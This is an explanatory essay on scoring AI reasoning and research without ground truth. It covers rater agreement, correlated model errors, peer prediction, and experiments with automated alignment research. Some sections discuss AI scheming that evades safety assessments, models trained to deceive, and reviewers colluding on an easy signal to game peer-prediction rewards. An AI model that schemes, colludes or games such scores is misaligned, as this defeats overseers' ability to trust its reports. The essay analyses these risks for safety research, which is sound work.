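In August 2026 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, working with Anthropic, published an index with consistency as one of its three parts. The index, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), is meant to measure reasoning on questions where evidence is scarce, nobody can practically verify the answer, and people have to rely on argument. Much work on reducing the risks of advanced AI involves such questions, and Cooper and colleagues expect models to lag there because developers train them mostly on tasks with reliable feedback.

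| Part | What the model does | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) | Rates arguments against a position, and scores well if its ratings match experts' | 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 expert ratings | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) | Gives probabilities or preferences that should not contradict one another | 567 constraints that people checked, out of nearly 14,000 that models wrote | 20% | 100 |
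| DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) | Answers multiple-choice questions about decisions | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

The ceiling for LMCA is 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy. The ceiling for the whole index is then

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

A score of 0 means random guessing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 plus or minus 2.1 points, and scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

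DTBench is the part of the index with the least room for improvement. Its questions concern situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, got 98% of them right. Random guessing gets 40%, according to Epoch AI, so 98% is about 97 on the index's scale. If Opus 5 did equally well, it averaged about 68 on the other two parts.

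ACCoRD, which makes up a fifth of the index, is the only part scored without an answer key. DTBench has correct answers, and it sets aside a further 130 questions about which decision theory a model favours because those have no correct answers. LMCA depends on expert labels, nearly all of them from Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. The index therefore measures how well a model reasons by the standards of a small group of researchers, with some protection against plain contradiction.

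### Why LMCA grades arguments

Nobody can mark a model right or wrong for its view on whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but people can often judge an argument about it, especially when they can see what the argument is replying to. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a critic who objects that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of happiness. If the proposal being criticised covers only finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and a reader can see this without knowing which moral theory is true. They also point out that people on both sides of a philosophical debate often agree on which arguments matter, which is why textbooks mainly teach arguments.

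One item in LMCA is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from two facts. "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". Three raters scored it between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, but Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9. Another critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the raters scored it between 0.95 and 1.

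To test their own reliability, four to six raters independently scored 52 critiques and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Before discussion, each rater's scores were on average 0.08 to 0.13 from the group's final average, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement. After discussion the distances were 0.06 to 0.07, while GPT-5's was 0.17. The raters' distances are slightly too small because each rater's own scores are part of the average. Raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct could still agree closely on how strong the critique was.

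Judging arguments reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Three large disagreements remained after discussion, one of them about how compelling an appeal to intuition was. Some positions also rest entirely on a contested claim, such as that God exists, so a rater has to take a side to score a critique of one. A model could also score well by recognising style, because the model-written critiques in the dataset are mostly weak and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong.

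Even a perfect judge of arguments could reach the wrong conclusion, because they would still have to weigh the good arguments on each side. Good ratings of the arguments would help a laboratory choose between projects A and B, but they would not settle the choice.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Agreement between two raters cannot separate their accuracies, but a third rater makes this possible. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo answer many questions with two options. Each option is right half the time, each rater errs equally often on both, and their errors are independent. Write a, b and c for their accuracies, and let x = 2a − 1, y = 2b − 1 and z = 2c − 1, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfection. The two-rater formula then gives

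2 × (agreement of Ana and Ben) − 1 = xy,

and the other two pairs give xz and yz in the same way. If Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ana and Cleo on 70%, and Ben and Cleo on 65%, then

xy = 0.48, xz = 0.40, yz = 0.30.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last leaves only Ana:

x² = (0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64, so x = 0.8 and a = 90%.

It follows that y = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so Ben is right 80% of the time, and z = 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5, so Cleo is right 75% of the time. Nobody has looked at a single correct answer. (The equations also allow x = −0.8, with all three raters worse than chance, so the examiner has to assume that they are better than chance.)

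The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general version in 1979, for questions with more than two possible answers and raters who make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the steps. A computer first estimates the probable right answer to each question, usually by majority vote. It uses those answers to estimate how often each rater gives each wrong answer, then re-estimates the right answers with more weight on the reliable raters. It repeats these last two steps until the estimates settle.

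Medical researchers had the same difficulty with diseases for which no test was perfect. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that doctors can estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests by giving both to two groups in which the disease is not equally common. Each group supplies three independent figures (the shares who test positive on both tests, on only the first, and on only the second). That makes six figures for six unknowns: how often each test detects the disease, how often each correctly clears a healthy person, and how common the disease is in each group. The method works only if each test is equally accurate in both groups and the tests err independently.

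### What happens when raters share mistakes

Now let Cleo copy all her answers from Ben, who is still right 80% of the time. Ana is still right 90% of the time. Ana agrees with each of them on 74% of the questions, and Ben and Cleo agree on 100%, so

xy = 0.48, xz = 0.48, yz = 1.

The same algebra gives x² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1, so x = 0.48, and Ana's estimated accuracy is 74%. It also gives y = z = 1, so Ben's and Cleo's estimated accuracies are 100%. The method counts their matching errors as correct answers and counts Ana as wrong whenever she is right and they are wrong.

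Much weaker dependence between raters can do similar damage. Suppose Cleo is still right 75% of the time, but she and Ben share some blind spots and agree on 75% of the questions instead of 65%. Their errors then have a correlation of about 0.29. The method estimates that Ana is right 81% of the time, Ben 89% and Cleo 82%, which puts Ana last even though she is the most accurate.

Three raters give three agreement rates, which are enough to determine their three accuracies but leave none to test the assumptions. Four raters give six agreement rates for four unknowns, so an examiner can sometimes notice that two raters are too alike. But extra raters do not help if the whole panel judges by the same wrong standard. If every rater favours proposals on fashionable topics and makes only independent errors in recognising them, the agreement rates will fit the equations perfectly, but the estimates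 will measure how accurately each rater recognises fashionable topics. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that the Dawid–Skene method uses majority votes to decide which of two hidden labels means "correct". The method therefore treats a mistake that most raters share as the right answer.

### How alike the errors of language models are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between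 more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs.

Two people who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, because some wrong options tempt almost anyone. This is a more innocent explanation than copying for the errors models share, but scoring answers by agreement requires independent errors, so tempting options mislead it just as copying does. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

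Using judges from several companies is a common precaution, but it seems to buy little independence among the strongest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, close to the 0.40 between judges within Google's Gemini family. That is well above the 0.29 that put Ana last. The usual formula, which *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives, converts such a correlation ρ into the number of independent votes that a panel of N judges is worth:

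effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.42 between judges, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent votes, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.42, or about 2.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar figure, about 2.2, for a real panel of nine, which did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

Errors were more independent between a leading model and a weaker open one, with a correlation of 0.07. Mixed panels may therefore estimate accuracy better, but weaker judges also make more errors, and the most independent panel does not always have the most accurate majority vote. Kim and colleagues sensibly recommend checking each judge against questions with known answers, but this again requires an answer key.

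### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Estimates from agreement assume that raters report what they think. Economists have also asked how to reward honesty when nobody can check a report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction* in 2005, which pays each person according to how much her report helps to predict someone else's. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested on language models,

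score = log P(other's answer, given mine) − log P(other's answer).

A small model called the expert supplies both probabilities. Suppose half of a laboratory's proposals are sound, and two reviewers each judge soundness correctly 80% of the time, independently. Before seeing any report, the expert gives a 50% chance that the second reviewer will answer "sound". If the first reviewer honestly reports "sound", that chance rises to 68%. When the expert treats every report as honest, an honest reviewer scores 0.07 on average (using natural logarithms), one who tosses a coin scores −0.07, and one who always reports the opposite of what she thinks scores −0.21.

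Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions with known answers, which they hid from the method. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which lowered their accuracy, then trained them again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. In other tests, they instructed some models to deceive and others to be honest. An ordinary LLM judge did worse than random guessing at telling them apart when the models were 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size.

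These results are encouraging for catching lies about questions with right answers, but less reassuring for questions of judgement, because the experiments depended on honest models whose answers tend to match the truth. If half the applicants are famous, both reviewers could ignore the proposals and answer "sound" only for those applicants. Once the expert learns this, each report predicts the other perfectly and earns about 0.69, ten times the reward for honest work. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty gives the highest reward among stable outcomes, but their proof assumes that each participant has only its own answer to report or distort, which rules out switching to an easier signal. They also acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion. Models with similar training might well converge on such a signal without planning to collude.

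In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec published the *Bayesian truth serum*, a survey method that does not need an expert who knows the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Answers get a bonus if they are more common than people predicted. If 40% of the scientists choose project A over project B but their typical prediction for A was 25%, an answer of A scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and an answer of B scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Each person also scores more for accurate predictions. The bonus encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Anyone who prefers A will expect A to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so expects an honest answer to score highest.

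Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to choose between answers, which can correct a majority that is wrong. Many people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also know that others get this wrong, so the right answer is more common than the group predicted. This works only if a minority know the truth and understand the popular mistake. If everyone surveyed believed in the aether, the method couldn't reveal that it doesn't exist. When a question has no right answer, as when scientists weigh novelty against dependable progress, the serum can at most reveal what they honestly prefer.

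*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a way to score forecasts whose outcomes will not be known for decades. Organisers split skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and reason well, their best strategy is to estimate the truth. Because the method does not require a known outcome, it can also score counterfactual forecasts, such as what a project would have produced had it gone ahead.

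Scoring forecasters against another group's median discourages them from reporting private knowledge. A forecaster who has seen unpublished results might believe that project A has a 60% chance of success but expect the other group's median to be 20%. With a squared penalty, she would expect a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 60% and none for reporting 20%. If both groups were made up of copies of one language model, they could predict each other almost perfectly and score well even if their forecasts were bad.

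### Consistent judges who may be wrong

The psychologist James Shanteau studied experts in fields without a correct answer to compare them with, and with David Weiss he proposed an index of expertise that needs only the expert's own judgements. An expert should rate different cases differently and rate the same case the same way twice, so

index = variation between different cases / variation between repeated ratings of the same case.

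Suppose a reviewer scores three proposals twice, some weeks apart. She gives the first 8 and 7, the second 5 and 5, and the third 2 and 3. In the usual calculation her index is 37.5. A colleague who gives the same proposals 6 and 4, 5 and 6, and 5 and 4 has an index of 0.5, and nobody should rely on his scores. But a reviewer who scored proposals by the length of their titles would give the same scores both times and have an infinite index. Shanteau and Weiss accepted that an expert can be consistent and discriminating about the wrong thing.

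In *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld in effect tested the index on language models. He approved 398 reworded versions of critiques from LMCA, measured how much each model's average rating changed with the wording, and divided this by how much its ratings varied across the whole dataset. This is roughly the inverse of Shanteau's ratio, with rewordings in place of repeats. Across 32 models, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.38 with error on LMCA, or 0.19 if he included one very inconsistent model. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, but it did no better than random ratings in Cooper and colleagues' earlier ranking.

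He also varied the instructions and settings for a single model, which is a more direct test of whether making a model more consistent also makes it more competent. The correlation between consistency and competence was 0.24 for GPT-5 Nano and 0.03 for an older model, Haiku 3. Small samples probably weakened these correlations, and Oesterheld treats the work as preliminary. Still, the index looks more useful for rejecting erratic reviewers or models than for finding the best ones.

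### Experts who never see the outcome

In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the quick and often excellent decisions of firefighters, published a joint paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for available cues to predict what will happen, and that the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters usually meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however experienced they are. They added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

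People who choose research directions get only limited feedback on their choices, because outcomes come late and rejected ideas never produce any. A grant reviewer often hears nothing even about the projects she approved. She may still learn to predict what other reviewers will say, because she gets feedback on that within weeks. A field could plausibly develop experts in this way who agree with one another, judge consistently and feel sure of themselves without becoming accurate about long-term value.

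The same person can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Reviewers get feedback on errors in proofs and missing citations, because a colleague or an author will point out their mistakes. They get much less feedback on which sound papers will matter. This difference could explain why Cortes and Lawrence found that the NeurIPS committees could spot poor papers but not good ones, though the committees' limited time could also explain it.

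Learning good judgement depends on stable patterns as much as on feedback. Mule and colleagues trained a small model on thousands of clear leaderboard results, more than any scientist sees in a career, but the cues it learned did not carry over to other fields or later papers.

Experts who get no feedback may still be right, but we can't believe them on the grounds that practice has trained their intuition. We have to rely on the reasons they can state. An examiner should therefore give more weight to a scientist who can explain why project A will fail than to one who only has a strong feeling about it. This is also the best reason to grade arguments, as LMCA does. The filter in *TASTE* is harder to defend on these grounds, because it selected the labels that researchers with at most four years' experience felt most confident about.

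The examiner can also ask the experts to predict results in their field that will arrive within months, such as whether a pilot experiment will replicate, then score their predictions when the results come in and give more weight to those who do well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis, developed a method of combining experts' estimates along these lines. An examiner who does this is assuming that a scientist who predicts pilot experiments well will also be good at predicting which new field is worth ten years' work.

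## Choosing what to research, where all four reasons apply

Choosing research directions is the hardest kind of judgement to score, because all four reasons for missing ground truth apply to it. Each problem has partial remedies, but one of the other problems usually limits how well they work.

Suppose the examiner wants to score the model's recommendation of project A over project B without waiting ten years for results. She asks five senior scientists, who split three to two. She then recruits more scientists and pays each of them to spend a week reading the literature and repeating the pilot experiments. Fewer of them misread a proposal, but scoring one test question has taken months of expert time, and those who value novelty still disagree with those who value dependable progress. To save money, she trains an LLM judge to predict the scientists' verdicts, and the judge learns their shared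 mistakes too. To find those mistakes, she would have to compare the scientists' earlier choices with the results, which means waiting again, and the projects they rejected have no results.

The laboratory could get the missing comparison by funding both projects, but it would pay twice and still wait ten years for a single pair of results. It could also settle the argument about values by declaring that it wants to open a new field and accepts a high risk of failure. The scientists would then only have to estimate which project is more likely to open a new field, but nobody could check that estimate for a decade.

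Errors also build up when one substitute stands in for another. Suppose the model agrees with the LLM judge on 85% of pairs, the judge agrees with the scientists on 75%, and the scientists pick the project that would turn out better 65% of the time. If the errors at each step are unrelated, we can double each rate, subtract 1 and multiply:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105.

The model then picks the better project about 55% of the time, or (1 + 0.105)/2. If a shared mistake makes the scientists right only 40% of the time, the last factor becomes −0.2 and the model does worse than a coin toss, at about 47%. The examiner can measure the first two rates this year, but not how often the scientists are right, because outcomes arrive late and nobody sees how the rejected project would have turned out.

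### An argument about automated safety research

AI developers face this problem when they use AI systems to study whether the next system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, imagine a series of such systems. Agent N and a team of human researchers produce an *overall safety assessment* of its successor, Agent N+1. This is an estimate of the probability that the successor is not *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The argument sets aside the possibility that Agent N itself is scheming, and runs roughly as follows:

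1. The developer needs an assessment that shows low risk and is also calibrated, so that systems given a 99% chance of being safe are safe 99% of the time.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise tasks. Researchers have to judge what a proxy, such as a test of honesty, implies about behaviour they cannot safely observe, and they have to combine many related pieces of evidence.
3. People make systematic errors on these tasks, so their work will contain errors that reviewers miss. The same is true of AI systems that learned from people's feedback.
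4. Reviewers will probably find AI errors harder to spot than human ones.
5. Most sciences eventually correct such errors through further work, but here an optimistic error could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds it.
6. An assessment could therefore survive careful review, indicate that a system is safe and be catastrophically wrong.

Because the assessment has to combine evidence, it can fail even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest Agent N+1 is not scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the developer starts with a 20% chance that the system is scheming, and each favourable result is half as likely if the system is scheming as if it is not. Ten independent results would cut the chance to about 0.02%. Now suppose there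 is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the papers would then have been favourable whether or not the system was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, and a thousand more papers built on the theory would barely reduce it.

The calibration that the first premise requires is also hard to check. A developer that gives each of ten successive systems a 99% chance of being safe would see no failures about 90% of the time if that figure is right, and about 60% of the time if the true figure is 95%.

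One objection to the fifth premise is that today's systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, so developers can still learn from their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, but reply that techniques tested on weaker systems may stop working on systems more capable than people. Neither side can test this yet, so the argument makes undetected errors plausible but doesn't show how likely they are.

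### Why reviewers may miss more

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the fourth premise. Developers train AI systems to win human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI systems also make strange mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Copies of one system share their training, so they are more likely to make the same errors. AI systems can also produce more research than reviewers have time to read properly. Future systems may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

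The effect of training on approval is the best supported, because it follows from how developers already train models, but it does not imply that more errors get through. Suppose a person's draft contains 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They find 11 and miss 9. If training on their feedback removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, a model's draft will contain 1 obvious error and 8 subtle ones. Reviewers will find two or three and miss six or seven. The model's draft is better than the person's, but reviewers catch 28% of its errors instead of 55%. The danger is that they take the draft's clean appearance as proof of quality, or approve three times as many drafts because each takes less time to correct.

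### The two routes that remain

Since people can't reliably mark hard-to-supervise work, Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI systems to do it well. One is *generalisation*, training on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, a developer might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. But the training can be no better than those tests, and the developer would have to judge the new designs to find out whether the skill carried over, which people do badly.

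The other is better supervision, usually called *scalable oversight*. Researchers could select better judges, or split a hard question into parts that people can check. Some parts would still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately dishonest model reveals about a large one. Someone would also have to put the parts back together. Debate between models treats a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody has fully worked out. Irving, who helped to propose debate, is one of these critics. An AI system could pick out the few most important papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but researchers would then have to trust its judgement of what is important.

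Bowkis and colleagues propose testing both routes on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on finished research that is too recent to be in a system's training data. This is sensible because both kinds of task supply an answer to score against. But success on the first kind would show only that a method can bring a non-expert up to the experts' level, not that it corrects errors the experts share.

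### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay that Bowkis and colleagues cite, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic because he thinks people can already evaluate much of this research well. He divides research by how people check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they run experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and they don't see the answer afterwards. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

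Carlsmith doesn't use the four reasons for missing ground truth, but his categories differ in how many of them they escape:

| Kind of research | Example | What it escapes | What it doesn't escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Making a model lie less often on a fixed test | All four, if the question is only whether the score improved | Whether this was the right score to improve |
| Normal science | Testing whether a training method hides cheating instead of removing it | Most of the delay and the missing counterfactual, because experiments are quick and have controls; in time, much of the disagreement that comes from error | The cost of repeating experiments, and whether the experiment was worth running |
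| Conceptual research | Planning an overall strategy for making advanced AI safe | None reliably | All four |

He thinks developers can start with AI systems that are about as good at safety research as the best human experts, so reviewers would not yet have to judge superhuman work. These systems would do a lot of normal science, including experiments on how to supervise conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them using the model and a supervision method. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether the method helps people find them.

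Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by working through it or by asking whether the professors who wrote it are reputable. People often take the second approach with colleagues, who they know are trying their best. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, but they could collect more by studying how its behaviour changes as the problems they can check get harder.

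Carlsmith's categories work well for single experiments, but real projects mix them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that searching a model for misbehaviour looks like a well-defined task but involves choosing which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar objection, that normal science relies on conceptual progress more than Carlsmith allows. Carlsmith accepts that putting the evidence together into a case for safety is partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that the first expert-level AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances that people can't test.

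Carlsmith also concedes that the proposed experiments are hardest to run in the fields that most resemble conceptual safety research, such as philosophy and forecasting the far future. A supervision method that works in string theory might still fail there. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. therefore both rely on some form of generalisation, and they differ mainly over how far to trust it.

### Ten failures with a score

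In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which describes an experiment that kept to the number-go-up end of this range. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests that disguise a harmful purpose. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

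Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", but says that many common failures can already be measured. The researchers chose the problems they studied partly because public benchmarks exist for them, so they could use a score to judge whether a fix works instead of relying on a fallible reviewer.

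For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that a method closes:

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero.

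The best methods improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

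Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see their results and improve their ideas. That feedback matters a lot when the scoring rule turns one setback into a zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, we would expect the highest score to be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true level. With four methods, roughly the number of ideas the researchers supplied per failure, it would be about 1.0 above. The gains on the unseen benchmark show that the agents' methods are not just lucky, but they don't show how much better the agents are than people.

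In a more direct test of research judgement, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own approach. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need an experienced researcher to choose a starting point. But the agents did need people to choose the problem and the benchmarks. On most problems, they settled on methods the literature already favoured. On flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers, following earlier published work.

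The scores can also miss harm they weren't designed to detect. The check on general abilities rejected a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, but a drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance, even though some cases used the same model. A person reading all ten results might have noticed the pattern, but the agents had no reason to look for it.

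The experiment doesn't show whether these ten failures matter most, whether lower scores mean safer behaviour in real use, or how to find failures that have no benchmark yet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. The agents were good at projects like the laboratory's project B, which have a familiar problem and a score to improve, but nobody asked them whether the money should go to a project like A.

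### Questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not published, and asked agents to write a publishable paper on each. One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by editing its internal weights. The other was how to detect when changes in the data have made a model that predicts from tables unreliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

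The papers received 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, and reviewers confidently rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the authors thought the agents' opening ideas resembled their own first approaches. The agents failed when those ideas ran into problems. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agent working on the detector tried a few signals on data with artificial changes, found none that worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could succeed. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Each agent used less than half its budget for model calls. A rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, made most of the same mistakes.

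The design deals with several obstacles at once. The answers were not online or in the training data, so the agents couldn't recall them, as they might in a backtest. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions for their own papers, so they needed less preparation than other experts to judge the work. They could also say exactly why a result was unconvincing, which a conference reviewer with only a few hours often can't. The original papers show what a human team did with each question, which provides a rough counterfactual for the agents' work.

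But two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that produced acceptable papers half the time would have a one-in-four chance of failing twice, and NeurIPS rejects most human submissions too. The very low scores are better evidence than the number of rejections. More cases would be hard to collect, because each one needs an unpublished paper, willing authors, days of their time and a week of computing. A question also can't be used once its paper is public.

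The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several were co-authors of the evaluation, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They also report that their co-authors disagree about why the agents failed, and there is no ground truth to settle the disagreement. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame poor reasoning or an early commitment that the agents couldn't abandon.

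AI reviewers might make grading cheaper, but this experiment can't show whether they recognise good research. A review agent that the team set up rejected every draft and raised many of the authors' criticisms. Kirgis and colleagues point out, however, that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The test would need to include some good papers.

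*Into the Unknown* (2026) tries to capture authors' judgement in rubrics so that it can be used more widely. Original authors read three AI-written follow-ups to their own paper, in random order and without knowing which model had produced which, and listed each one's major weaknesses. The researchers then compared these lists with rubrics written before the authors had seen any of the AI papers. Depending on the breakdown, the rubrics covered 89% to 100% of the authors' criticisms on average, but the assessments matched only 69% to 100% of the time. A rubric can apparently include the right concerns and still lead to the wrong verdict on them. The researchers suggest adding newly discovered weaknesses to the rubrics as agents improve, so scientists will have to keep reading the papers.

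### When the agent chooses the question

In both the Anthropic experiment and the shadow evaluations, people had already decided what was worth studying. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) left that choice to the agents and had two AI systems review the five resulting papers. Each reviewer read every paper twice.

Gemini 4 Argon gave the papers an average of 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. Each system was fairly consistent, and its reviews of the same paper differed by only about half a point on average. On one paper, Gemini recommended minor revisions, while Muse Wonder recommended rejection in one review and major revision in the other. Replacing human experts with these systems would make grading cheap but would not remove the disagreement.

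They both rated the papers high for correctness and low for novelty, and gave the research questions similar averages, 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. Similar averages don't show that they preferred the same questions, and with five papers there is little to compare. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they also judged that the main answer was partly predictable from the design of the study. An agent that asks questions with predictable answers will make few mistakes that a reviewer can point to, so a reviewer who marks mainly for correctness will reward it, even if a laboratory would have learned more from a failed attempt at project A.
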